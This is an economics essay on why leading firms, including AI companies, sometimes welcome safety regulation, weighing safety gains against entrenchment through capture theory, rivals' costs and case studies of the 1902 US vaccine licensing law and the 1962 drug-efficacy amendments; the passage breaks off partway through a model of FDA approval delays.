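# When Dominant AI Firms Welcome Safety Regulation: Safety Gains and Entrenchment

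## Why a dominant firm may want to be regulated

Safety regulation is law that restricts what firms may make or sell in order to prevent harm. Firms mostly resist it because compliance costs money, but occasionally the largest firms in an industry ask for it. The rule they ask for may make products safer. The same rule may also cause entrenchment, meaning lasting protection of leading firms from competitors, whether or not anyone intended it.

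In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate committee for an agency that could license AI systems and revoke their licences. The economist Bruce Yandle recounts in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* that Microsoft and Google soon called for regulation too. By 2026 the leading companies were also requesting mandatory testing and a slower pace of development. These requests are puzzling because they ask the state to restrict firms that compete hard for customers and capital.

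### What counts as capture

Sceptics explain a dominant firm's support for regulation as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. People usually trace the idea to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler wrote that an industry normally obtains its regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have associated it with the term ever since.

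Stigler argues that an industry can use the state's power to coerce in four ways: to get subsidies, control the entry of new rivals, hold back substitute products, and fix prices. An industry with political influence will usually prefer controlling entry to receiving cash subsidies, because newcomers would enter the industry to share the cash. Stigler's example was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

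Stigler also tested the theory on truck weights. By the early 1930s every American state limited them, and heavy trucks do damage roads. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads ran long hauls, on which trucks threatened them less. They were also looser where the highways were better, as we would expect if states were only protecting their roads. So even in Stigler's own data, the limits reflect both private interest and public reason.

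Stigler thought that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners received a quota of 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. His theory therefore concerns the gains of an industry as a whole, and doesn't by itself explain why a rule would favour the biggest firm.

Many readers think Stigler went too far, and an essay at ProMarket lists his famous sentence as the first of the article's weaknesses. The more serious problem is his method of deducing a law's purpose from its effects, which treats whoever gained from a rule as its intended beneficiary. The economist Roger Noll saw that this reasoning could be circular, because every rule moves income from someone to someone else, so a search for winners will always find some.

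Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote Noll's warning and propose a stricter definition. On their account capture has occurred only if regulation is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A claim of capture then needs three things:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn
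- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate industry action strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Neither profit nor motive alone is enough to meet this high standard. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases of capture, but they think wrongly finding capture is a far more common error. They call the airline board perhaps the closest thing to a full demonstration of capture in American history, but even there they find proof of industry intent elusive.

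Capture can be strong or weak. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Under weak capture, the industry has reduced the rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. There is also corrosive capture, in which firms get a rule loosened or left unenforced, the opposite of the capture Stigler described.

The first of the three requirements is the hardest to apply here. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using enacted statutes as a stand-in for the public interest, so that capture shows up as a departure from them. This works when an agency drifts from its mandate, but it is much less useful when the suspicion is that large firms shaped the statute itself.

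### Raising rivals' costs

The argument that a dominant firm in particular may want regulation came from antitrust economics. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled an industry in which one large firm sets the price and a fringe of small competitors follows it. Raising the competitors' costs increases the large firm's profits at once, even if none of them leaves the market, whereas selling below cost to drive them out would lose it money on every sale while it waited. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the leader almost nothing.

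The tactic may well raise the leader's own costs too. It still pays if the market price rises by more than the leader's own average cost. When the rule leaves demand unchanged, and the leader holds its output steady, their model gives the price rise as

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + *d* ÷ (*s* × (1 − *m*))]

where *d* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price goes up 1 percent, *s* is the percentage by which the small firms then expand their output, and *m* is the leader's market share.

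Suppose that *d* is 0.5, *s* is 1 and the leader has 60 percent of the market. A rule that adds $9 to the rivals' cost of making one more unit then raises the price by $4. If the same rule adds $3 to the leader's average cost, the leader earns an extra dollar per unit. If the leader instead has 90 percent of the market, the price rises by only $1.50, less than the $3 added to its average cost, so it loses money from the rule. The motive is thus stronger for a leader with substantial competitors than for a near-monopolist, at least where the rule raises the cost of each unit. Fixed costs, such as the price of an audit, instead drive some small firms out and discourage others from starting.

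No company publicly campaigns for regulation on this ground, and it seldom has to. Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists takes its name from laws against selling liquor on Sundays. Baptists wanted the ban for moral reasons, bootleggers wanted a day without legal competition, and Yandle thinks rules last especially well when they have both kinds of supporter. Yandle applies the theory to Altman's testimony and puts Altman in both camps. Altman's appeal may be altruistic ("who can know?" Yandle asks), but a company that helps write everyone else's standards also gains a first mover's advantage.

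R Street, a think tank that favours private governance of AI over statute, describes competitive pressure that might lead AI companies in particular to want regulation. It estimates that quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and says the technical lead passes among five or six firms, with some ten others close behind. Firms under this pressure have much to gain from a barrier to competition. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that a badly designed technology law benefits a few large companies, while its costs are spread so thinly over the public that nobody organises against them.

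All this shows that dominant firms have a motive to want regulation, which by Carpenter and Moss's standard is where an inquiry begins. Motive alone does not prove R Street's stronger claim that such coalitions produce the same result as direct industry lobbying, however sincere the safety advocates are. For example, the fact that bootleggers also wanted liquor shops shut has no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about liquor.

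### Buyers who cannot judge safety

A firm can also want a rule because it makes a good product but cannot prove it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated this problem with used cars. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that owners value a car at exactly its quality, and that buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car should sell, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But buyers cannot see quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, and buyers refuse to pay 1 for something they value at 0.75. At any lower price, the better cars still on offer are withdrawn too, and buyers again value the average remaining car at only three-quarters of the price, so no cars are sold.

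In Akerlof's account, this happens because good quality raises the average for the whole group of sellers, so the group gets most of the reward and the seller who paid for the quality gets little. Government action may therefore leave every party better off. Private institutions can also solve the problem, but Akerlof warned that they tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

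Hayne Leland found in 1979 that a minimum quality standard, a legal floor under what anyone may sell, raises welfare in a number of cases. Leland also found that when a profession or industry sets the standard itself, it is likely to set it too high. The intuition is that a higher standard reduces the number of sellers and lets those who remain charge more, so they keep gaining from strictness after their customers have stopped. Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises the article, reports that the standard could be either too high or too low. It adds that certification, which labels good products without banning the rest, would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps.

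Later work narrowed the case for minimum quality standards. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that the lemons problem is general. But he found that, under different assumptions about suppliers' costs, quality is not always too low and licensing is not always desirable. Carl Shapiro showed that even the best standard generally removes products some customers would like to buy.

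These models deal only with harm to the buyer, who would avoid it if properly informed. A label does little to protect bystanders, because they are not the ones reading it. Arguments for AI regulation that rest on catastrophe are about harm to bystanders, so certification is a weak substitute for regulation in these cases, and the worry about standards that the industry sets for itself remains.

If the public cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, one firm's disaster damages the reputation of all of them and drives away their customers, and the largest firm has the most to lose. A scare that cut everyone's sales by 5 percent would cost a firm with $2 billion in revenue $100 million, and a firm with $40 million in revenue $2 million. The large firm therefore has a commercial reason to want its small competitors held to a standard, which is compatible with wanting fewer accidents. A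 law would bind even the firms that declined to sign a voluntary code.

### A promise that the law enforces

Firms may also want a rule because each would behave more safely if it could count on the others. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a model of this for AI. It has two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for some particular use. The order of play runs as follows:

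1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, for the specialist, for both or for neither.
2. The two companies bargain over how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist invests and brings the technology from zero to some level of safety.
4. The specialist invests and raises it further, or leaves it as it is.
5. The product earns revenue, which the two share.

In the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Either company may withdraw if it would lose money. The table shows the outcomes, with revenue split equally in every case.

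| Rule | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Floors of 0.50 on the generalist and 1.00 on the specialist | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

With no rule, each company adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The floor in the second row is 0.49, just below that total, yet it lowers safety. The generalist knows that the law will make the specialist reach 0.49 however little the generalist invests, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist then does all the safety work for almost no profit. With an equal revenue split, any floor on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a badly chosen one can reduce safety by up to a quarter from the market level. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and they prove that some floor backfires for any revenue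 split that gives both companies a share.

In the third row, safety doubles and both companies earn more, but they cannot reach this outcome by agreement alone. Once the generalist has invested its 0.5, the specialist earns 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, compared with 0.25 if it adds the 0.5 it promised. The smaller contribution reduces the generalist's profit to 0.125. The generalist foresees this and does not invest. A legal floor prevents the specialist from underinvesting, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why real companies openly call for regulation.

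The generalist's profit rises by about as much under the rule that lowers safety as under the rule that doubles it. A regulator therefore could not use the generalist's approval to tell which rule improves safety.

It is less clear how far this carries over to a race between AI laboratories. The model's companies are partners in one supply chain and share its revenue, which safety is assumed to raise, whereas rival laboratories do not share revenue. Their problem may have a similar structure if each would gladly spend more time on testing provided the others did too, but someone has to show that their payoffs look like that. The model also has no entrants, so it cannot be used to study entrenchment. And a cartel would also ask for a binding agreement among competitors to go slower, which is close to Yandle's complaint about the AI companies.

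### A mild rule in place of a harsh one

Sometimes the firm would prefer no rule but expects one anyway. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, but that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He added that the commission could serve as "a sort of protection against hasty and crude legislation hostile to railroad interests".

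Historians have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected to happen. It is still good evidence of the motive, and R Street attributes a similar motive to AI companies today, which it thinks are trying to head off costlier laws.

This motive produces different evidence from the desire to burden rivals. The rule a firm supports will tend to be cheap for everyone to comply with, including small firms, and the public will lose the protection of a stronger law that never passed. Carpenter and Moss call this danger corrosive capture. A researcher who looked only for barriers to entry would find none and might wrongly conclude that the rule was not a result of capture.

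### The same cost with and without a safety gain

An invented example helps to distinguish profit from safety. A large firm has $2 billion in yearly revenue and a small one has $40 million. Each keeps 20 percent of revenue as profit, so they earn $400 million and $8 million. A new law requires tests that cost every firm $10 million a year. That is 0.5 percent of the large firm's revenue and 25 percent of the small firm's. The small firm would lose $2 million a year, so it closes.

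The large firm takes over the $40 million of sales, worth $8 million in profit at the usual margin. If nothing else changed, its profit would be $398 million, slightly less than before. But with its competitor gone, it can raise prices by 1 percent without losing customers, which adds $20.4 million and brings its profit to $418.4 million. As in Salop and Scheffman's condition, the large firm profits from the rule because the price rises by more than its own cost, 1 percent against roughly 0.5 percent.

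Before the law, the public in this example also faces a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $200 million a year. That chance stays at 2 percent in the first version, where the tests are useless, and falls to 0.5 percent in the second, where they work.

| Yearly result | Tests do nothing | Tests work |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm's profit | up $18.4 million | up $18.4 million |
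| Small firm's profit | down $8 million (closes) | down $8 million (closes) |
| Customers' bills | up $20.4 million | up $20.4 million |
| Expected accident losses | unchanged | down $150 million |
| Society as a whole | $10 million worse off | $140 million better off |

The first three rows are identical because the large firm has the same reason to support the law in both versions, and the small firm disappears in both. A critic could therefore prove that the law enriched the leader and removed its competitor without showing anything about accidents, and proof that accidents fell would not answer that criticism. Even in the good version, cheaper tests for small firms might have prevented as many accidents and left the competitor in business.

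Sam Peltzman, an economist who revised Stigler's theory, holds that rules that may improve health or safety on balance can still harm competition (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). The examples are the American requirement that drug makers prove new drugs safe and effective, and the bank reforms of 2010. Large firms could bear both more easily than small ones.

Any rule that a leading firm has welcomed therefore raises four questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others:

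1. Who supported the rule, and why?
2. What did it cost, and who paid?
3. What happened to safety?
4. What happened to entry by new firms?

Finding out why a firm supports a rule requires letters, testimony and lobbying records, since its public and private reasons may differ. Working out how the rule burdens firms of different sizes requires separating fixed costs from costs that grow with sales, because fixed costs weigh most on small firms. Measuring the rule's effects on safety and on entry requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, and any test for telling a safety gain from entrenchment depends on those two effects. There are decades of experience with the older cases in drugs, banking, telephones and chemicals, but the AI laws of 2025 and 2026 have had very little time to show an effect on accidents or entry.

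## Vaccine makers and the United States licensing law of 1902

The Biologics Control Act of 1902 gave the US government its first control over how companies made biologics, medicines such as vaccines and serums that come from living things. Congress passed it within months of the deaths of about two dozen children. The largest manufacturers wanted the law and probably helped shape it.

Smallpox vaccine and diphtheria antitoxin mattered far more than the other biologics. To make smallpox vaccine, producers infected calves with a mild related virus and collected material from the sores. To make diphtheria antitoxin, they injected horses with the poison that diphtheria bacteria secrete, waited weeks or months for the horses to develop a defence against it, and bottled the serum from their blood. Parascandola reports in *The Public Health Service and the Control of Biologics* that antitoxin cut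 the death rate from diphtheria in Paris hospitals from 52 to 25 percent.

In the United States, public laboratories were among the first to make antitoxin. New York City's Board of Health began distributing it in January 1895, and the Hygienic Laboratory, a small federal bacteriology lab, soon followed. Two drug companies, Parke-Davis of Detroit and H. K. Mulford of Philadelphia, then quickly began producing it on a large scale. Smallpox vaccine had long come from "vaccine farms", small businesses that often consisted of only a stable and an operating room. *Early smallpox vaccine manufacturing in the United States* (Esparza, Lederman and colleagues, 2020) lists 14 of the best known in 1897.

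### The deaths of 1901

Doctors already knew that antitoxin could carry tetanus. *Tetanus in Diphtheria Antitoxin* (February 1901) reported about twenty deaths in Italy among patients given serum from a single institute in Milan.

The St. Louis health department made its own antitoxin on a small budget. A part-time bacteriologist ran the work with a janitor's help and kept the horses on the poorhouse grounds. That autumn a retired milk-wagon horse named Jim developed tetanus a few days after giving blood. The department should have thrown the serum away, but its stock from earlier bleedings had run out. Somebody put an earlier date on the bottles and sent them out without testing the serum on guinea pigs. Thirteen children died of tetanus, and a coroner's jury blamed the department's negligence.

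Around the same time, during a smallpox epidemic, roughly eighty recently vaccinated people developed tetanus in Camden, New Jersey. Eleven died, though some later histories say nine. Almost all the vaccine had come from Mulford. Camden's board of health found no contaminated vaccine and concluded that the wounds had become infected when the scabs came off. But doctors had never seen so many tetanus cases after vaccination and kept suspecting the vaccine, and nobody settled the question.

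The scare cost more lives. In Chicago, diphtheria deaths rose by a third in November 1901 as parents refused antitoxin for their children.

Parents and doctors could not tell a clean product from a dirty one by looking at it, and sellers' assurances did not help. In 1895 the army pathologist Walter Reed examined vaccine from firms that claimed to sell it free of bacteria. He concluded that such claims deserved no credence, according to *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics (1901–5)*. In December 1901 Parke-Davis wrote to medical journals to deny that its vaccine had been used in any of the tetanus cases in Camden and five other places. "We incriminate no one's vaccine," the company added in *Parke, Davis & Company's Vaccine Virus* (1902). A careless firm could have written the same letter, so Parke-Davis was in much the same position as Akerlof's owner of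 a good used car.

### What the law required

The Act prohibited the sale of any "virus, therapeutic serum, toxin, antitoxin, or analogous product" across state or national borders, or in the District of Columbia, unless it came from a licensed establishment. Licences lasted one year. The government could inspect the premises and suspend or revoke a licence. The Act also required every label to carry the licence number and an expiry date, and banned false labelling.

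Congress took the list of products from French and Italian law. The French statute, which a medical journal printed in 1895 under the title *France*, already required government authorisation and inspection.

The American law contained almost nothing about how to make a safe product. The first regulations took effect in August 1903 and dealt mainly with procedure. They also required the Public Health Service, the federal agency that ran the programme, to buy licensed products on the open market and test them. A manufacturer whose product failed had fifteen days to correct the fault before facing suspension. In 1905 the agency issued a standard that firms could use to measure the strength of their diphtheria antitoxin, and in 1906 it ordered them to test every batch of smallpox vaccine for bacteria, including tetanus.

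Unlike later drug law, the Act also did not require a product to work. The agency worried that its licence number would help sell worthless medicines, so it read the list of products as narrowly as it could. It still licensed a range of tuberculosis treatments, none of which cured the disease.

### Who wanted it, and why

Officials had seen a need for control years before the companies asked for it. *The Diphtheria Cure*, an 1895 article, relays a warning from Joseph Kinyoun, the director of the Hygienic Laboratory, that "many worthless articles" would soon be on sale as antitoxin. Kinyoun had just watched Prussia decide to test all serum before use. In February 1902, the laboratory's next director, Milton Rosenau, told New York doctors that smallpox vaccine from various manufacturers contained large numbers of bacteria, and he called for government control.

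Historians disagree about who initiated the bill. Parascandola, who was the Public Health Service's historian, writes that the Medical Society of the District of Columbia proposed it with the laboratory's cooperation, and Ramunas Kondratas gives a similar account. Jonathan Liebenau concluded in a 1987 history of the drug industry that the large manufacturers had initiated it, but he cited no document for this. The agency's papers on the bill are missing from the archives.

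The circumstantial evidence favours Liebenau. Senator John Spooner introduced the bill on 4 April 1902, and President Roosevelt signed it on 1 July. Congress held no hearings, floor debate or recorded votes on it, though it generally disliked regulating business. Spooner was one of four senators who controlled the chamber, and the four held up the Food and Drugs Act, which some industries opposed, until 1906. The licensing bill went to the committee on the District of Columbia, an odd choice for a law on national commerce. The committee's chairman, James McMillan of Michigan, had earlier sided with Parke-Davis in a dispute over free livestock vaccine from the Department of Agriculture.

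The Medical Society's supporting statement cited the deaths in St. Louis, where a city laboratory was at fault, but left out Camden, where suspicion had fallen on Mulford. The simplest explanation is that the society, or whoever asked for its help, did not want to embarrass the companies behind the bill.

The companies' greatest fear was that governments would make these medicines themselves. Mulford had sued several times to stop public production, and more than four thousand doctors and druggists had signed a petition asking New York City to end it. The physician W. R. Inge Dalton told a meeting in December 1901, according to *New York Medical Jurisprudence Society* (1902), that health boards should leave the work to firms with "millions invested in their plants". In June 1902, however, the Massachusetts board of health recommended that the state produce smallpox vaccine and distribute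 it free. Federal licensing offered the public a different reason to feel safe while leaving the business in private hands.

The large producers also stood to gain from the loss of small ones. A few weeks after the Act passed, Parke-Davis sent the government a list of rules it wanted, including requirements for expert scientists, a skilled veterinarian, modern sanitary buildings and "very rigid and searching tests". It wrote that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us". A company that already had the staff and buildings could write this to restore public confidence or to raise its rivals' costs. Either motive could explain the letter, and Parke-Davis may well have had both.

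### What it cost, and which firms closed

The dollar cost of compliance is unclear, but much of it was fixed. Both Parke-Davis and a vaccine farm with a few calves needed a clean stable and someone who could test for bacteria.

Surgeon General Walter Wyman, who headed the Public Health Service, described the first round of inspections in a 1903 address. Inspectors visited ten plants, recommended licences for six and refused four. Two of the four corrected their faults and were reinspected, and eight American establishments received licences in all. Several others closed rather than let inspectors in. *An Analysis of the United States and United Kingdom Smallpox Epidemics* reports that four firms went out of business. Esparza and colleagues count thirteen licences by 1903, two of them foreign. Their count is probably higher because it runs to a later date. Parke-Davis held licence number 1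 and Mulford number 2.

Some small firms survived. A vaccine farm in Marietta, Pennsylvania, received licence number 3, and the Fluid Vaccine Company of Milwaukee, which Esparza and colleagues describe as basically a one-man operation, was still on the list in 1912.

New firms also entered the market. The Cutter Laboratory in California, which had mainly made vaccines for cattle, sold its first smallpox vaccine in 1904. Lederle was making antitoxin in New York by 1907 and became one of the country's leading drug companies, according to *Diphtheria Antitoxin, Biologicals, and the Growth of Mulford and Lederle Laboratories*, a history from the American Association of Immunologists. In a history from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the bacteriologist Margaret Pittman counts six American licences for smallpox vaccine in 1903. Esparza and colleagues list eight in 1912.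 Only one American manufacturer was left by the 1960s, but the Act is a poor explanation for this because there had been six decades of mergers in between.

Nobody knows how many producers were active when the Act passed, and many vaccine farms lasted only a short time anyway. So although the licensed industry stayed open to newcomers, we cannot say what share of the old industry the law removed.

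City and state laboratories survived the Act. It covered only products sold across borders or in the capital, so a city could keep supplying its own residents without a licence. The St. Louis laboratory, whose failure did much to bring about the law, would apparently have been exempt. New York City's health department obtained a licence but stopped selling antitoxin outside the city in 1903. Massachusetts expanded its public production, and North Carolina began making typhoid vaccine in 1913.

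If the law hurt anyone besides the firms that closed, it was probably the buyers. In 1904 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* complained of an "antitoxin trust" that it said had raised the price of serum to unreasonable levels. The complaint is consistent with a market with fewer sellers, but the journal offered no proof that licensing had caused the increase.

### Contamination after 1902

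Rosenau and his successor at the Hygienic Laboratory, John Anderson, reported that vaccine contained far fewer bacteria after the Act. They also reported that it had become unusual for infected vaccinations to leave people with arms too sore to work for days or weeks, which had often happened before. Both men ran the programme they were judging, but there is no particular reason to doubt that vaccine got cleaner.

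It is harder to tell how much of the improvement was due to the law. Producers had already begun to store vaccine in glycerin, which kills many bacteria. In 1899 one of them advertised this as a cleaner alternative to vaccine dried on "points", under the heading *Unsafe, Unscientific, Unreliable!* Pennsylvania had inspected vaccine plants and tested their products before the federal government did. The College of Physicians of Philadelphia (2012) attributes the growing safety of vaccine to glycerin, advances in microbiology and increasing regulation. Glycerin cannot be the whole explanation, since Rosenau found that it did not reliably stop tetanus.

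The epidemic caused a surge in demand for vaccine in 1901 and 1902, and producers probably cut corners to meet it. Contamination would likely have fallen after the rush even without a law.

Britain could serve as a comparison because it had the same science but no licensing. *Government-Guaranteed Sera* (1912) complains that any British firm could still make and sell serum. But its complaint is about old serum that had lost its strength, and it gives no contamination rates to compare with American ones. The record therefore does not let us separate the law's overall effect from that of better bacteriology.

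A few improvements did come directly from the government's work. Two plants corrected their faults after inspectors refused them licences. By 1905 officials had bought weak antitoxin on the open market and taken steps to have the batches it came from recalled. In 1917 the laboratory began checking every batch of three serums that commercial firms had struggled to make well. Its director, George McCoy, wanted the scientists doing this testing back for research, but he told manufacturers in 1921 that he was reluctant to stop because the serums had been so unsatisfactory before it began.

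Licensing also had failures. Investigators traced a 1908 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in cattle to contaminated smallpox vaccine imported several years earlier, which inspectors had evidently missed. In 1955 Cutter, which had been licensed for half a century, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. More than 260 people contracted polio, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002).

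### Whether closing unsafe producers is capture

A vaccine licensing law is meant to stop unsanitary producers from selling vaccines. If every closure counted as evidence of regulatory capture, any effective minimum quality standard would look corrupt. Closures alone therefore cannot establish capture, even when the surviving firms are pleased by them.

A critic would also need to show, for example, that the standard was stricter than safety required or that inspectors were gentler with large firms. The evidence that the standard was too strict is weak. Refused plants could correct their faults and reapply, and a one-man company could pass. Favouritism is harder to rule out, because Mulford received the second licence while doubts about its vaccine remained unresolved.

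The deaths of 1901 also give little reason to think that small private firms were the main danger. A city laboratory caused the deaths in St. Louis, and the vaccine under suspicion in Camden came from one of the largest companies in the business. Because nobody inspected the firms that closed to avoid inspection, we can't know whether they were filthy or were clean but unable to afford a bacteriologist.

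By Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, the evidence is strong for industry intent but weak for harm to the public. The Act moved policy towards cleaner medicine, which the public needed. Any harm more likely came from losing the option the companies hoped to prevent, which was for governments to make vaccines and supply them cheaply or free. After St. Louis, we can't assume that this would have been safer, though it might well have been cheaper.

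The companies' support for regulation had limits. In 1914 the Public Health Service asked Congress for explicit power to set standards of purity and strength, and for criminal penalties for selling contaminated products. The drug manufacturers' association opposed the bill, mainly because it wrongly believed the bill would let officials refuse licences to products that did not work. By early 1917 it had dropped its opposition, on the ground that the bill added nothing serious to existing law. The House had passed the bill by then, but the Senate never took it up.

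## Drug approval in the United States: proof of efficacy and industry fees

The 1902 licensing law covered only vaccines and serums. Since 1938, companies have needed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear a new drug as safe before they can sell it. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 also required them to prove that the drug works. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and in exchange the agency accepted review deadlines.

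The drug industry opposed much of the 1962 law and lobbied for the 1992 law, but the 1962 law seems to have helped the largest companies more. The industry's support for a law is therefore a poor guide to who gained from it.

### A law the industry did not ask for

The 1962 law began as an attack on drug prices. *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019) describes those prices as a growing strain on Americans in the 1950s. In 1958 the Federal Trade Commission reported that the antibiotics business had consolidated until three manufacturers accounted for 47.4 percent of production. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee then held hearings on the prices of steroids and tranquillisers. Pharmacy trade journals were hostile and, according to AIHP's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past*, raised the threat of "Socialized Medicine" whenever opposition to Kefauver seemed to cool.

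Kefauver's bill would also have forced companies to license their patents to competitors after three years. This provision was probably the greatest threat to the leading firms, and Congress dropped it.

The rest of the bill might have died too if not for thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. Congress then passed the amendments unanimously. The FDA had never approved thalidomide, because a reviewer had held it up on safety grounds under the 1938 law. The existing law had therefore worked, but the disaster won votes for a different requirement, proof that drugs are effective.

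The amendments required companies to show in controlled studies that their drugs worked. According to the FDA, they also required the agency to review whether the drugs it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962 were effective. They allowed the agency to set manufacturing standards, required it to inspect factories regularly, and transferred control of prescription drug advertising to it.

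Companies kept resisting after the law passed. Upjohn sued to keep selling Panalba, a two-antibiotic combination that expert reviewers had judged ineffective, and lost in 1970. The 1962 law is a weak candidate for capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, since most of the industry's effort went into opposing it.

### The fall in new drugs

Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost in 1973. He counted "new chemical entities", meaning drugs made of a single compound that nobody had marketed before, separately from other new drugs, which were largely new combinations of old ingredients. His yearly averages were:

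| Kind of drug | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

The average number of new chemical entities fell from 42 a year before the law to 16 after it. Peltzman used the pre-1962 relation between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law. He attributed the shortfall to the law.

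Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile of Peltzman in a libertarian magazine, summarises the costs he attributed to the law. He thought it had doubled the cost of developing a drug and that weaker competition had raised consumers' drug bills by $50 million a year. Sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented cost a net $300 million to $400 million a year, by his estimate. He found almost no benefit, because the proportion of new drugs that didn't work seemed to be the same as before.

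That last finding rests partly on sales data. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors with useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have found out, and sales of new drugs would have dropped off a few years after launch. Under the new law, sales should have dropped off less, but he saw little difference. The argument works only if doctors can tell from their own patients whether a drug works. Often they can't, because many patients recover anyway, which is why researchers run controlled trials.

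Critics have also replied that the fall began before the law. Peltzman's own table partly supports this, since other new drugs were already down by a third in 1959–1962. New chemical entities look steady until 1962 when averaged over four years, but they peaked in 1959 and then declined. Thalidomide would have made both companies and the FDA more cautious even without the law. A projection from the 1950s therefore probably attributes to the law some of the decline that had other causes, though the drop after 1962 is too large and lasting to dismiss.

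Peltzman's comparison also leaves out drugs that were already on the market before 1962. According to The Clinical Times, the FDA reviewed about 4,000 of them, which led to the withdrawal of hundreds that could not be shown to have a benefit. A patient who takes a useless medicine loses money and may go without a better one, so these withdrawals should count as a benefit of the efficacy requirement. The steep fall in combination products is also not clearly a loss, because many of them, like Panalba, were of doubtful value.

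The law's effect on safety in the narrow sense is harder to detect. The FDA could already refuse dangerous drugs, and nobody has a good count of the accidents that factory inspections and stricter advertising rules prevented. The clearest gain was in drugs' effectiveness. Whether that gain was worth the lost drugs depends mostly on how many of them would have been valuable, which we can't observe.

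### Small firms lost more than large ones

A trial costs about the same whoever runs it, so we would expect the requirement to prove efficacy to burden small companies most. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tested this by comparing the research productivity of American companies with that of companies in Britain, which had access to the same science but faced lighter rules. The comparison helps answer the objection that the decline began early, because a worldwide shortage of good ideas would have affected Britain too.

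Thomas found that FDA regulation had devastated the research productivity of smaller American companies. The largest companies also lost some productivity but apparently gained overall, because they faced less competition and sold more. Salop and Scheffman described this outcome, in which a rule raises the leading firm's costs but still increases its profits. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, likewise found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational firms, and they considered regulation a major cause of the rising costs and risks of innovation.

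Britain is an imperfect control because it also tightened its safety checks after thalidomide, but if anything this would make the American effect look smaller than it was. Thomas's result is therefore fairly strong evidence of entrenchment from a law that the industry had resisted and that had a real public purpose.

### How a neutral agency can favour large firms

Large companies also had the advantage of faster FDA approval for their drugs once the rules were in place. Stigler's followers took this as a sign of capture. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed that the same pattern can arise even when no company influences the agency.

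In Carpenter's model, the agency protects its reputation. Approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous damages that reputation, and a recall cannot undo the damage because it confirms the mistake. Waiting gives the agency more evidence, so it delays approval for a while even when a drug's apparent benefits exceed its apparent dangers, and it delays longer when it knows less about the drug.

What it knows depends partly on the company. Carpenter assumes that a drug's danger has one part peculiar to the drug and another that reflects how careful its maker is. The agency learns about the maker from each product it reviews. Its uncertainty about a new drug then shrinks as the trial evidence comes in:

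uncertainty after time *t* = 1 ÷ (1/*v* + *t*/*n*)

where *v* is the uncertainty at the start and *n* measures how noisy the trials are. (Uncertainty here means the statistical variance of the agency's estimate of danger.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the uncertainty about any new drug is 1 and the uncertainty about an unknown company is also 1, so the company's first application starts at 2. For a company with nine approved drugs, the model reduces the uncertainty about the company to 0.1, so its next application starts at 1.1. Suppose also that *n* is 1 when we measure time in years and, to simplify Carpenter's rule, that the agency approves a promising drug once the total uncertainty falls to 0.5. The unknown company then waits 18 months and the familiar one about 13, even though their drugs and evidence are equally good.

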